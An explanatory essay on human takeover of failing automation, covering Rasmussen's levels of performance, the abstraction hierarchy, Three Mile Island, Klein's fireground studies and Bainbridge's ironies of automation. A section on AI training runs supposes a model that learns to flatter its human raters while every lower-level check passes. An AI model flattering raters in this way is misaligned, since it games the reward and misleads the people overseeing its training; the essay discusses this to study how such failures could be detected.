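# Knowledge-based reasoning and human takeover when automation fails

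## Skill-, rule- and knowledge-based performance

Human takeover means that a person assumes control of an automated system, or takes over diagnosis, when the automation fails or meets something it cannot handle. Airlines, power companies and the operators of large computer services all rely on takeover as a fallback. In AI development, AI systems may design or run the training and deployment of other AI systems, and people likewise expect to step in if those systems fail.

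Takeover works best for failures that somebody has foreseen, because engineers can write procedures for them and crews can rehearse those procedures. When a failure is new to the operators and the designers did not anticipate it, no habit or procedure fits. Whoever takes over must then work out what is happening, and what to do, from an understanding of how the system works. Takeover can serve as a fallback for such failures only if people keep enough of that understanding and can use it in time.

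Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, gave a widely used account of knowledge-based reasoning. His group began studying the reliability of nuclear plant equipment in the 1960s, and found that it could not treat the equipment separately from the people running it. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992), a paper on control-room displays, describes the group's review of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents. The group found that the errors behind the accidents arose when operators faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. In ordinary conditions, a trained operator could often make up for even a poor control panel.

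Rasmussen published his framework in 1983. He observed that automated plants do not need people for their normal functions but depend on a large staff to handle the remaining states, which are badly structured and mostly unforeseen.

### What controls an action

Rasmussen sorted human performance by what controls it. In skill-based performance, such as handwriting, cycling or playing an instrument, a practised pattern of movement runs without conscious control. The movements are too fast for a person to correct each one by looking at its result, so an internal model of the surroundings has to guide them, and the senses mostly keep that model aligned. Rasmussen cited a laboratory task in which people followed a target swinging to and fro. At somewhere between 0.5 and 1 swings per second, they stopped correcting their errors and began to generate the whole pattern themselves. People usually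 cannot explain how they perform such skills.

Rule-based performance covers familiar situations that call for a sequence of such routines. The person recognises the situation and applies a stored rule or procedure. The rule may come from experience, a colleague, a manual or earlier problem solving. People keep the rules that have worked, a process Rasmussen compared to survival of the fittest. A good rule therefore reflects only how the system has behaved so far, and the person following it may never spell out the goal it serves.

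Knowledge-based reasoning begins when a person has no rule for the situation. The person needs an explicit goal and tests several plans against it, either by trial and error on the system itself or by predicting what each plan would do. Prediction requires a system model, which is the person's internal representation of how the system works. Trial and error can be disastrous on a reactor or a live computer service, so the person has to test most plans mentally, and the quality of the model limits the quality of the plan.

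The three levels can operate together, and Rasmussen warned under his diagram that it barely captures how they interact. A technician tracing an unfamiliar fault may reason about the circuit, follow a standard routine to test part of it and handle the probe without thinking, all within a minute. Conscious attention can also adjust a skill in general terms, as when a driver notices that the road is slippery. Rule-following also depends on understanding, because a stored rule does not include a check on whether it is reaching the goal. To make that check, a person must analyse how the system is responding, which is knowledge-based work done alongside the rule.

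People move to a higher level when a disturbance interrupts the routine or when no rule they know matches what they see. They move down with practice, as a plan once worked out laboriously becomes a rule and a much-used rule becomes a skill. A task therefore has no fixed level. Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen (1981), in *Notes on human performance analysis*, a Risø report on nuclear operators, point out that the same activity may demand careful planning from one person and be routine for another. The level can also change for the same person over time, since people lose knowledge they do not use.

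### Signals, signs and symbols

People also take in information differently at each of the three levels. Rasmussen illustrates this using a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve. The meter's needle moves over a scale marked with the desired flow, or set point.

An operator holding the flow steady treats the needle as a *signal*. The gap between needle and set point varies continuously, and the operator makes manual corrections to close it, much as a driver keeps a car in its lane.

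The same needle can serve as a *sign*, a cue for a stored rule that the operator can follow without any theory of pipes or liquids. If the valve is open and the needle is at the set point, the flow is correct; if the needle is elsewhere, the operator adjusts the flow. If the valve is closed, the meter should show no flow, and if it shows some, the operator recalibrates it.

If the operator recalibrates and the needle returns to the same wrong place, the operator has no rule left to apply. The operator must then work out why a working meter would show flow past a closed valve, and one possible answer is a leak. The reading is now a *symbol*, meaning that it represents a property of the system and the operator can reason with it.

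The display itself has not changed. Rasmussen held that the category generally depends on the intentions and expectations of the person looking, not on the form of the display. *From Rasmussen to Moylan*, a post on the software engineer's blog Surfing Complexity, uses the mercury in a thermometer as an example of a signal, a traffic light as a sign and a service's error log as symbols, because log messages take much more work to interpret than a spike in a graph of the error rate. These examples are helpful, but they treat the category as a property of the display. An engineer who has seen one log message fifty times, and restarts the server whenever it appears, is using it as a sign.

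The distinction matters for takeover because signs can only start or modify stored rules. A sign refers to an action and contains no information about how the system works, so it cannot help anyone build a new rule or predict how the system will respond to a disturbance nobody has encountered before.

### Three classes of event

Vicente and Rasmussen classify events by how familiar they are to operators and whether designers anticipated them. *Familiar* events happen often, so operators have acquired the skills to deal with them. *Unfamiliar but anticipated* events are rare, so operators have little experience with them, but designers foresaw them and provided support such as a procedure, a decision aid or an automatic controller. Neither operators nor designers have prepared for *unfamiliar and unanticipated* events, so operators must improvise.

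Only unanticipated events force knowledge-based reasoning. Operators respond to familiar events from experience. For anticipated events, the designer has already done the reasoning and stored the result as a rule, so the operator has to recognise the event and carry out the rule. However, an anticipated event becomes, in practice, an unanticipated one if the operator cannot find the right procedure or the procedure does not fit.

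Vicente and Rasmussen report a consensus that it is not technically feasible for designers to anticipate everything. They cite the task force that drew lessons from the Three Mile Island accident, which pointed out that the events used as the basis for a plant's design are representative scenarios. Designers choose events that are likely and severe enough to be worth considering, so the list does not cover everything that can happen. Vicente and Rasmussen add that unanticipated events are the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. That judgement dates from 1992 and is based on industries such as nuclear power, but the limits of such lists apply to any system whose designers prepare for failures by listing them.

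An automatic controller is one way designers prepare for events they anticipate. The more of those events it handles without help, the larger the share of human takeovers that begin with an event nobody foresaw.

### Three Mile Island

Rasmussen's main example is the 1979 accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four men, including control room operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, dealt with its early stages. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account of the first day, describes the first actions that operators learn for an emergency as "ingrained, almost automatic and unthinking".

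In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core without boiling. The operators had come to judge how much water the whole loop held by the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the loop. Vicente and Rasmussen explain that this cue works while the loop is in its usual state. Once the water reaches saturation, the combination of temperature and pressure at which it boils, pockets of steam form and the level no longer tracks the amount of water. The operators did not know where the cue stopped being valid, so they took a high level to mean that the loop held too much water, although it was losing water.

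Frederick's testimony to Congress closely fits the framework. He said the control room indications worked for the accidents that designers had anticipated, but might lead an operator to wrong inferences in others. He had attributed the high level to excess water because he was interpreting the gauge by the emergency procedure, which was based on the designers' list of accidents. "Hardly any of the measurements that we have are direct indications," he told the committee. In Rasmussen's terms, he was reading the level as a sign, a cue for a step in a procedure. Had he read it as a symbol, he would have had to ask what else could raise the level, such as boiling elsewhere in the loop.

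Faust described a crew trying to decide which of several procedures to follow when no procedure had been written for the event. Rasmussen took this as evidence that people find it hard to stop searching for a rule that does not exist. Vicente and Rasmussen review experiments in which people similarly stick to what is in front of them. In one, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of possible faults with whole categories missing. People tended to overlook the missing categories, and telling them to think beyond the diagram reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it. Technical experts did no better than novices.

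The high level in the pressurizer also led the operators to cut the emergency injection of water. According to the Atomic Insights blog post *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, they did this because their training and procedures called for it given the symptoms they saw. The author accepts the common view that without that step the accident would have been a minor event, but disputes that the step was simply operator error. This is an advocate's reading, and Frederick and Faust had their own reasons to point to gauges and procedures. But the physics of the misleading level, which does not depend on anyone's testimony, also supports the conclusion that the crew followed a rule in conditions where it did not hold.

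### Errors at each level

James Reason, a British safety researcher, based his classification of human error on Rasmussen's levels. Slips and lapses belong to skill-based performance. The plan is sound, but the person carries it out wrongly or forgets something. Mistakes are faults in the plan. A rule-based mistake applies a bad rule, or a good rule in the wrong circumstances. A knowledge-based mistake occurs when no rule is available and the person reasons badly or has a faulty model of the system. *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis*, a study of junior doctors, classifies leaving the tourniquet on a patient's arm after inserting a cannula as a slip or lapse. Going for an electrocardiogram before checking the patient's airway is a rule-based mistake.

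Hollnagel and colleagues had earlier drawn up a decision tree for tracing an incident report to the mechanism behind the error, using categories that a preliminary analysis of 200 American reactor reports had shown to be typical. The analyst first asks whether the situation was routine. If it was, the possible mechanisms are imprecise execution, performing the right act on the wrong component, and a stronger habit taking over. If the situation was not routine but existing know-how covered it, the analyst asks whether the operator recognised the pattern and recalled the procedure correctly. If the situation was unique, the analyst first asks whether the operator realised that it called for analysis. An operator who did not realise this, and responded to a familiar cue that was only part of the available information, has taken a "familiar association short cut". The crew at Three Mile Island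 seem to have made this error.

The tree is least detailed for knowledge-based performance. Once an operator has begun to reason, the analyst can separate failures to gather information from failures of inference, but all failures of inference fall into one category, inadequate attention to conditions or side effects. Hollnagel and colleagues hoped that simulator studies would let them divide this category further, since routine reports contain too little information about what an operator was thinking.

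Rasmussen attributed the difficulty of knowledge-based reasoning to limited attention. The causes in a plant form a network, but a person can keep only a few elements of a problem in mind at once and has to work through the network as a chain of separate steps. People prefer chains of simple steps, and once they have started on one, they seldom go back to develop another explanation. Thinking more abstractly about the system, in terms of functions instead of parts, reduces the load, but people still have to reason one step at a time. Vicente and Rasmussen described perception as fast, effortless and parallel, and analysis as slow, laborious and more prone to error because working memory is limited.

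They describe an old experiment in which the psychologist Egon Brunswik gave people a size-judgment problem in two forms, one to solve by eye and one by arithmetic. The answers people gave by eye clustered around the right value. More people got the answer exactly right by arithmetic, but the standard deviation of the arithmetic answers was more than ten times as large. A later study of highway engineers by Hammond and colleagues also found that analysis could produce extreme errors. Neither task involved diagnosing a fault, so the factor of ten means little for a control room. The pattern is still a warning against relying on a single person's reasoning in an emergency, because a faulty chain of inference can produce a very large error.

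Errors of this kind are also hard to catch. After a slip, the result differs from what the person meant to do, but in a mistake the action follows the plan exactly, so nothing looks wrong to the person who made the plan. In a passage reprinted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason wrote that mistakes "can pass unnoticed for long periods" and that, even after someone detects one, people may argue over whether it was a mistake.

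### Experts who act by recognition

Contrary to what this account predicts, the psychologist Gary Klein found that experts in unusual emergencies mostly do not spend much of their time reasoning. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about 32 incidents that were non-routine or posed a command challenge. The interviews yielded 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At 127 of them, he had recognised the situation as a familiar type and done what was typical for it. Commanders rarely felt that they had made a decision, and about 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

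Klein and colleagues summarised this as the recognition-primed decision model, in which the commander considers options one at a time instead of comparing them. He recognises the situation and immediately thinks of one plausible action. If there is time, he imagines carrying it out, then uses it, modifies it or drops it for the next one.

Vicente and Rasmussen accept the finding and treat it as evidence that people lean towards the lower levels whenever they can. It challenges the framework less than it first appears to, partly because these incidents were unusual but not novel. The officers had been through hundreds of house fires. One fire, at an oil pumping station, was outside their experience. It took almost a week to contain, and the commander eventually brought in consultants. Recognition accounted for 10 of the 22 decisions there (45%), compared with 117 of 134 (87%) in the other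 incidents. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) repeats the figure of 117 of 134, which excludes the pumping station.

The contrast is in the direction Rasmussen would predict, but it is based on one fire, in which people also had hours to deliberate and made many of the decisions in groups. The officers were recalling events, some of them years old, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives that an officer had passed over. The researchers also did not formally check whether different coders would classify a decision the same way.

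There is also some doubt about what "recognition" covers. In one rescue, a semi-conscious woman hung from the supports of a highway sign. The commander imagined fitting the standard harness and saw that turning her over would endanger her and his crew, while attaching it from behind would strain her back. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons, and within a minute had settled on a firefighter's ladder belt, which was a new option for that type of rescue. He considered the options one at a time, as the model predicts. But to reject the harness he had to work out what it would do to her, which is the kind of thought experiment that Rasmussen placed at the knowledge-based level. His reasoning was also fallible. The belt was made for sturdy people in heavy coats, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only later that he could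 have used a plain rope. Klein and colleagues were counting how often people compare options, not how often they use a system model.

Vicente and Rasmussen reply that people can work at the lower levels only in familiar situations, because they have to be attuned to the cues they perceive. One commander in the study knew that smoke should turn whitish within a minute once water reaches the seat of a fire, and could feel underfoot that a roof had gone spongy, which no manual can convey. A novel failure may produce no cue that anyone has learned to recognize. In complex technical systems, operators also usually cannot see the important properties with the unaided eye, so they depend on what the designers chose to display.

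Recognition can still protect people from something they do not understand. In one house fire, an officer led his men inside and directed water at what looked like the seat of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming intensely hot and very quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed a mismatch among the heat, the sound and the effect of the water, which normally go together. He did not need to know what was wrong to decide to leave. The crew at Three Mile Island did not have that option. A reactor core goes on producing heat after shutdown, so somebody had to decide whether to add water or hold it back, and the right answer depended on what was happening inside the loop.

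## The abstraction hierarchy as a model of a whole system

A crew that must choose between adding water to a reactor and withholding it needs a model of the plant that still works in conditions nobody has rehearsed. A general reason is a result from linear systems theory, cited by Vicente and Rasmussen, that every good controller must be or contain a model of the system it controls. The result does not specify what a person's model should contain. The model needs enough detail to locate a fault, which a statement of the plant's purpose lacks, but a full wiring diagram is too detailed to reason with in an emergency.

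Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy describes the same system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical form, and links each level to the next. He developed it by studying what people said aloud while they repaired computers and controlled process plants.

### Five levels of description

Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, defined the levels of the abstraction hierarchy for DURESS, a simulated plant in which two streams of water feed two heated reservoirs. The operator controls six valves, two pumps and two heaters, and must keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C while meeting outside demand for water from each.

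| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supplying enough water at the set temperatures |
| Abstract function | The flows of mass, energy, information or value that achieve the purpose | Mass and energy entering, stored in and leaving each reservoir |
| Generalised function | Standard functions that produce those flows, whatever the equipment | Heating, cooling, and adding, storing and removing water |
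| Physical function | The components, their characteristics and their connections | Valves, pumps, heaters and reservoirs, with their settings |
| Physical form | The appearance and location of the components | Where each valve is and what it looks like |

The second level, abstract function, consists of quantities such as the mass of water in a reservoir, and the laws that relate them. It is the least intuitive level because it contains no equipment. In DURESS, the mass of stored water changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, and the temperature depends on the stored energy divided by the stored mass. The next level, generalised function, consists of the ordinary processes behind these flows. Surfing Complexity's *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy* (2022) explains the levels with a car's accelerator, whose purpose is to make the car go faster. One of its abstract functions is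 to transfer power from the power source to the wheels, whether the car has an electric motor or a petrol engine.

Every level of the abstraction hierarchy describes the whole system, and the links between levels run from means to ends. A parts list, by contrast, divides a system into smaller things, such as a plant into loops and a loop into pumps. For any item in the hierarchy, the level above contains the reason for having it, and the level below contains the ways of achieving it. A heater in DURESS exists to supply heat, the heat supply maintains the energy balance, and the energy balance keeps the water at the right temperature. Analysts can also divide a level into parts where that helps, such as splitting one of the water streams into its three valves and its pump.

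The links between means and ends can be many-to-many, and they show side effects that a parts list would not. Because temperature depends on mass as well as energy, an operator who adds water to restore the volume may also cool the reservoir. This connection is physical, so no redesign could remove it. Other connections result from design choices. Either stream can feed either reservoir, so adjusting a valve for one reservoir may change the flow to the other. Giving each reservoir its own stream would end the interference, but the operator could no longer reroute water around a blocked pump.

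The links also shorten a search. Vicente and Rasmussen describe someone repairing a television who first asks which function has failed, decides that it is the power supply, and then examines only the components that serve it. A parts list can also narrow the search, but not reliably to the relevant components, because components that sit together may serve different purposes. Rasmussen also stressed that moving up a level removes detail but adds the principles by which the lower-level parts work together. Someone who knows each part separately may not know these principles.

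### Reasons run down, causes run up

Rasmussen held that people can define a fault only by reference to what the system should be doing, and that this standard comes from the system's purpose. A burst pipe, for example, obeys the laws of physics just as an intact one does, and it counts as faulty only because someone wanted the water to go elsewhere. The reason a valve should be open likewise starts at the top of the hierarchy, with the demand for water, and runs down through the mass balance and the function of adding water to the valve itself.

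A malfunction starts at the physical end of the hierarchy, and its effects travel up. In DURESS, a leak in a reservoir first disturbs the function of storing heat and water. That changes the stored mass and energy, and eventually the reservoir can no longer meet its temperature or supply targets. The system's purpose cannot explain the leak, because no one intended it.

Someone diagnosing a fault needs to reason both down and up the hierarchy. Rasmussen saw in his recordings that troubleshooters worked down from a system's purpose to establish what a part should be doing, then up from physical causes to explain what it was doing. A person who knows only the components can predict that a stuck valve will stop the flow, but cannot tell whether a particular flow is wrong. Someone who knows only the purposes can see that the plant is failing without knowing what to repair.

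The distinction helps explain what went wrong at Three Mile Island. The crew inferred the amount of water in the cooling loop, an abstract-function quantity, from a tank level that no longer tracked it. Knowing the gauge or the emergency procedure better would not have helped them much unless they also understood how the two levels of the hierarchy connect.

### Faults as broken constraints

The case for using the hierarchy on novel failures depends on an argument that Rasmussen's group made at Risø and Vicente and Rasmussen set out in their 1992 paper:

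1. Designers build a system in a particular way for a particular purpose, so certain relations between its variables hold while it works properly. These relations are its constraints.
2. To say that the system is working normally is to say that its constraints hold.
3. A fault changes the system's structure or functioning, and so breaks at least one constraint.
4. Detecting a fault therefore amounts to detecting a broken constraint.
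5. To see that a constraint has broken, a person needs to know the state of every variable in it.
6. Nobody can know beforehand which constraint a fault will break, so the person needs the complete set of constraints that bear on the system's goals.

Constraints have an advantage over a list of faults because they describe only correct functioning. Someone has to think of leaks before writing a procedure for them, whereas checking that the water going in equals the water going out plus the water stored can also catch a loss that nobody imagined. Some diagnostic algorithms that reason from first principles use the same idea.

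When a tank leaks, mass is still conserved, because the water is still somewhere. The broken constraint is the mass balance for the tank as designed, which assumes that water can leave only through the outlet. A constraint of this kind combines a law of nature with an assumption about how the system is built, so if the measurements don't satisfy it, either the assumption or one of the measurements is wrong.

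The sixth step matters most. An operator will not detect a fault this way if it disturbs none of the constraints the operator can check, and it is hard to prove that a list of constraints is complete. Vicente and Rasmussen conceded that a fault might change a system's structure so that a property nobody chose to display becomes important. They imagined someone tying shoes by remote control, using meters that show only the positions of the laces, the shoe and two robotic arms. If a lace snapped, its tension would help to identify the problem, but no meter would show it.

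Vicente and Rasmussen answered that the hierarchy should still give an operator a basis for control, because the original design limits the means available for dealing with any fault and the conservation laws continue to hold whatever has broken. This reply is strong for water and heat, which have to go somewhere, but much weaker for a system whose important properties obey no such law. Even with a complete set of constraints, the argument shows only that people could detect a fault. They add that an operator may overlook the information or misinterpret it.

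### A worked example: the missing kilogram

Suppose a heated tank's inflow meter reads 10 kg/s and its outflow meter reads 8 kg/s. The mass in the tank should increase by 2 kg/s, but the level gauge shows an increase of only 1 kg/s. The operator knows that the readings don't satisfy the mass balance without having any particular fault in mind.

The difference could come from a leak of 1 kg/s or from an inflow meter that reads 1 kg/s too high, in which case the missing water never entered the tank. The mass balance cannot distinguish these faults, but the energy balance can, because water entering at 10°C carries less energy than water leaving at 40°C.

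It takes about 4.18 kJ to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. Relative to water at 0°C, each kilogram carries about 42 kJ when it enters and 167 kJ when it leaves. Suppose the heater supplies 1,254 kW, just enough to warm 10 kg/s of incoming water to 40°C, and the tank is well stirred and loses no heat through its walls. Based on the meter readings, the stored energy should then rise at 334 kW, which is 418 kW from the incoming water plus 1,254 kW from the heater, minus 1,338 kW in the outflow.

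| Situation | Rise in contents | Rise in stored energy | Energy shortfall | Tank temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected from the meters | 2 kg/s | 334 kW | None | Steady |
| Leak of 1 kg/s | 1 kg/s | 167 kW | 167 kW | Steady |
| Inflow meter reads 1 kg/s too high | 1 kg/s | 293 kW | 42 kW | Rising |
| Outflow meter reads 1 kg/s too low | 1 kg/s | 167 kW | 167 kW | Steady |

A leak removes a kilogram of hot water every second, so the energy balance falls short by about 167 kW. If the inflow meter is wrong instead, the shortfall is only 42 kW, the energy the missing cold water would have brought. Both figures depend on measuring energy from 0°C, but their difference, about 125 kW, does not. With the faulty meter, this 125 kW heats the tank, because the heater is set for 10 kg/s of cold water and only 9 kg/s is arriving. In a tank holding 10,000 kg, the temperature would rise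 by a little under 0.2°C a minute, so the operator might have to watch the thermometer for several minutes before being sure which fault it is.

An outflow meter that reads too low produces the same pattern as a leak, since in both cases an unrecorded kilogram of water leaves at 40°C. A level gauge that registers only half of the true rise would also match it. The operator needs another measurement to tell these faults apart, and could switch off the heater, close the inlet and the outlet, and watch the level. The level will fall if the tank is leaking. If it holds steady, the meter or the gauge is faulty, and a second meter on the outlet could then show which.

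The broken mass balance was enough to detect the fault, but diagnosing it took a second balance and an experiment on the plant. The tank also has to be safe to shut in for a few minutes, and a reactor may not be. Small faults are even harder to find, because if each meter is accurate only to within 2%, the errors could hide a leak of 0.2 kg/s.

### Evidence from people at work

Vicente and Rasmussen reviewed several studies in which researchers recorded people solving problems and mapped what they said onto levels of abstraction. Rasmussen studied professional troubleshooters working on real electronic faults, and Itoh, Yoshimura, Ohtsuka and Masuda studied nuclear plant operators. Earlier psychologists had found similar results with people solving practical problems and with world-class chess players, as did a later study of expert programmers. In nearly all of this work, people began at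 a high level and gradually narrowed in on details, as they would if they were using the links between means and ends to limit the search.

This makes the hierarchy plausible as a description of how skilled people think, but it is a lenient test, because researchers decide what the levels are for each system and can often fit a transcript to them afterwards without ruling out other schemes. Many studies had found that experts organise their knowledge in "functional hierarchies", but Vicente and Rasmussen declined to count these as evidence for Rasmussen's version because the studies rarely defined the structure precisely enough.

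More importantly for takeover, the finding that experts move between levels does not show that doing so helps them solve a novel failure. Testing that would require comparing people who have such a model with people who lack it, on faults new to both groups. *Making the abstraction hierarchy concrete* (1994) instead presented detailed examples intended to show that the representation contains enough information to reason about unanticipated faults. Such examples show what someone with the model could infer, but not whether a tired operator would infer it with alarms sounding.

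Most of this research also concerned individuals. *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams* (2006) noted that researchers had widely used the levels to explain individual behaviour, and examined two energy distribution teams. In a team, one person may understand the energy balance while another knows where the valve is, so linking the levels can depend on a conversation between them.

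### Morten Lind's critique

In *Coping with complexity*, Rasmussen and Lind (1981) proposed that computers combine plant measurements into information at several levels of abstraction, to help operators handle disturbances. Morten Lind, an engineer at the Technical University of Denmark, later criticized the hierarchy in *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003). He used examples from power plants to argue that it had both conceptual and methodological problems.

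His main complaint was that the definitions of the levels, and of the means-ends relations between them, were too vague, and he called for more precise distinctions. He also wanted analysts to give up the fixed number of levels and pay more attention to how they identify levels. He accepted that any attempt to clarify the definitions would reduce the range of systems to which the hierarchy applies.

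A direct published reply is hard to find, but Vicente and Rasmussen had already conceded part of the point in 1992. They described the hierarchy as a framework for developing representations, with a number of levels that varies from one kind of system to another, and offered five only as a useful number for process control. This partly answers the objection to a fixed number, but it does not help an analyst who cannot decide whether "cooling" is a generalised function or a physical one. Two analysts who decide differently may write down different constraints. Their disagreement does not affect the tank calculation, because its balances are the same whatever anyone calls the levels. The objection is stronger where the analyst has no equations to use in deciding what to include.

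In *Means and ends of control*, Lind (2004) raised a second difficulty that concerns automation directly, which is that systems with embedded controls, such as a thermostat or an automatic valve, do not fit easily into the hierarchy. Other researchers had modified the hierarchy to accommodate these systems, but Lind argued that this was a deep problem for means-ends analysis in general, which lacked a proper definition of control.

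Suppose that an automatic controller now holds the tank's level steady by adjusting the inlet valve. If 8 kg/s flows through the outlet and 1 kg/s leaks away, the controller raises the inflow to 9 kg/s. The level stays on target, so the leak shows only as a difference between the inflow and the flow through the outlet. The controller is hard to place in the hierarchy because it is a piece of equipment, which suggests physical function, but its job is to enforce a goal for the whole tank. Lind proposed treating control as a relation that assigns roles to subsystems. This produces separate but entangled hierarchies for the process and its control.

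Someone who takes over from a controller needs a model of both the tank and the controller. An operator with only a model of the tank would not know that the controller has been compensating for a leak, or that the level will start to fall if they return the valve to its usual setting.

### A hierarchy for an AI training run

Training a large AI model also has a purpose, flows and equipment, so an analyst can try to describe it in the same way. Engineers feed the model batches of text, divided into short units called tokens, and measure its error in predicting them, called the loss. They then calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each of the model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce the loss. In one common arrangement, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients so that every copy receives the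 same update.

The hierarchy below is an illustration, and another analyst might draw it differently.

| Level | In the training run | A constraint that someone could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional purpose | Producing a capable model that behaves as intended, within budget | Results on tests kept out of the training data reach the target |
| Abstract function | Information passing from the data, through gradients, into the weights | Tokens read equal the number of updates times the batch size |
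| Generalised function | Loading data, calculating and averaging gradients, updating weights, saving copies | All copies of the model have identical weights after each update |
| Physical function | The chips, network links, storage and software, with their settings | Two identical chips running the same repeatable calculation return the same result |
| Physical form | Racks, cables and cooling equipment in a building | Each cable runs to the port marked on the plan |

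Some of these constraints work much like a mass balance. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the run should have read 4 billion tokens after 1,000 updates. If the loading records add up to 3.9 billion, 100 million are missing, and engineers can discover this without having foreseen how tokens could be lost.

When a chip sometimes returns a wrong answer, comparing the copies of the weights catches only some of its errors. An error made while the chip updates its own copy will make that copy differ from the others, but if the chip makes the error earlier, while calculating a gradient, averaging spreads it to every copy. The copies still agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error, and an engineer would have to repeat the calculation on a different chip to find the fault. As in DURESS, the causes run up the hierarchy, from a faulty component through a disturbed function to a rising loss.

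Lind's difficulty with embedded controls recurs here. Engineers often cap the size of each gradient so that one bad batch cannot wreck the weights. The loss may then look almost normal for a while even though a fault is producing enormous gradients and the cap is acting on nearly every update. Anyone taking over the run needs to know that the cap exists and how often it has been acting.

The comparison with a plant fits less well for what the model learns. Engineers can use the results of smaller runs to predict roughly how the loss should fall, but they are relying on an observed regularity, not a conservation law. A failed mass balance means that something is wrong with the plant, its description or its meters, whereas a higher loss than predicted may come from a fault, harder data or a poor prediction.

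A run can also satisfy every constraint in the lower levels and still fail to achieve its purpose. Suppose engineers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, and it learns to flatter the raters. The token count is right, the copies agree, the chips calculate correctly and the ratings rise as planned. The failure is in the link between high ratings and good answers, which nobody has an equation for. At this point the higher levels also stop explaining what the parts below them are for. A designer installed each heater in DURESS to do a job, but nobody chose the model's individual weights, so no design document explains what each one is for.

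Rasmussen anticipated part of this problem. He observed that people hardly ever predict one another's behaviour from physical causes, because humans are too complex and flexible. They rely instead on what they know of a person's intentions, values and capabilities. *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management* (Rasmussen, 1985) treated causal and intentional systems as different cases for the hierarchy. Rasmussen had already predicted that explanations by intention would become more important as information and control systems grew more complex, and that people would use them for the technical systems themselves.

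Such explanations can be useful for a trained model. An engineer who suspects that training has taught the model to please its raters can predict and test for flattery in situations the raters never saw. The engineer can also turn the suspicion into a constraint, such as that the model should assess an essay the same way no matter who claims to have written it. But this constraint comes from somebody's idea of good behaviour, and the engineer had to suspect flattery before writing it. Such a check is more like a list of known faults than a mass balance, which would have revealed the missing kilogram whatever the cause.

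## How monitoring automation erodes system knowledge

A system model helps in a takeover only if the operator still has it and can recall it under pressure. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes both less likely. Writing about automated process plants and aircraft, she pointed out that designers who try to eliminate an unreliable operator still leave that operator every task they cannot automate. A takeover usually means that something is wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

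Bainbridge's paper appeared the same year as Rasmussen's framework. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2017) considers Rasmussen's work on process operators perhaps the strongest influence on Bainbridge's paper.

### Bainbridge's five mechanisms

Bainbridge's argument combines several independent mechanisms. One is that people retrieve knowledge from memory efficiently only if they use it often. Her example was a school subject that someone has not thought about since passing the exam. An operator who last reasoned about an energy balance three years ago might recognise it in a textbook but fail to think of it when alarms are sounding.

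Operators who work out for themselves how to control a plant form ideas about what the process might do, derive strategies from them and see whether the strategies work. Bainbridge held that this type of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it was effective. Classroom theory without practical exercises is a poor substitute. Trainees will not understand much of it because they have no framework that makes it meaningful, and they will not remember much because they have not learned to recall it as part of the job.

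Even an operator who knows the plant thoroughly needs to know its current state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Bainbridge wrote that they built up a set of predictions and decisions that would be useful later, not just a list of readings. Operators who suddenly take over from a computer have had no chance to do this, so they must act on minimal information until they have had time to check and think.

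The operator also has to notice that something is wrong. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

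Finally, automatic control can "camouflage" a fault, as the tank's controller did when it raised the inflow to match a leak. Suppose 8 kg/s flows through the outlet, the leak starts at zero and grows by 1 kg/s every hour, and the inlet valve can pass at most 12 kg/s. The controller gradually opens the valve, and the level stays constant for four hours. The valve is then fully open, but the leak keeps growing. A tank holding 10,000 kg would lose 1,800 kg in the next hour and be empty less than two and a half hours after the level first moved. Anyone watching only the level would see nothing wrong for four hours, then take over with the leak already at 4 kg/s and no spare inflow. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to watch for unusual changes in the variables. In this tank, the slow opening of the valve would have revealed the leak.

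### Decay and non-formation

An organisation can lose its knowledge of how a system works through disuse, because former experts forget it or their successors never learn it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

If she was right, early experience with automation is a poor guide to later safety. Takeovers may go well while the former manual operators are still at work, because these operators have experience that the automated plant no longer provides. Managers may wrongly conclude from those takeovers that monitoring is enough to keep people ready.

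Decay and non-formation also require different evidence. To show decay, researchers have to test the same people before and after a period of working with automation. That test cannot detect non-formation, because people who never had a skill would show no decline, so researchers have to compare people who learned with automation to people who learned without it.

Losing manual skill can interfere with reasoning too. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that a former expert who is out of practice may also cause these swings, and will then find it hard to tell whether they come from a fault or from a misjudged action.

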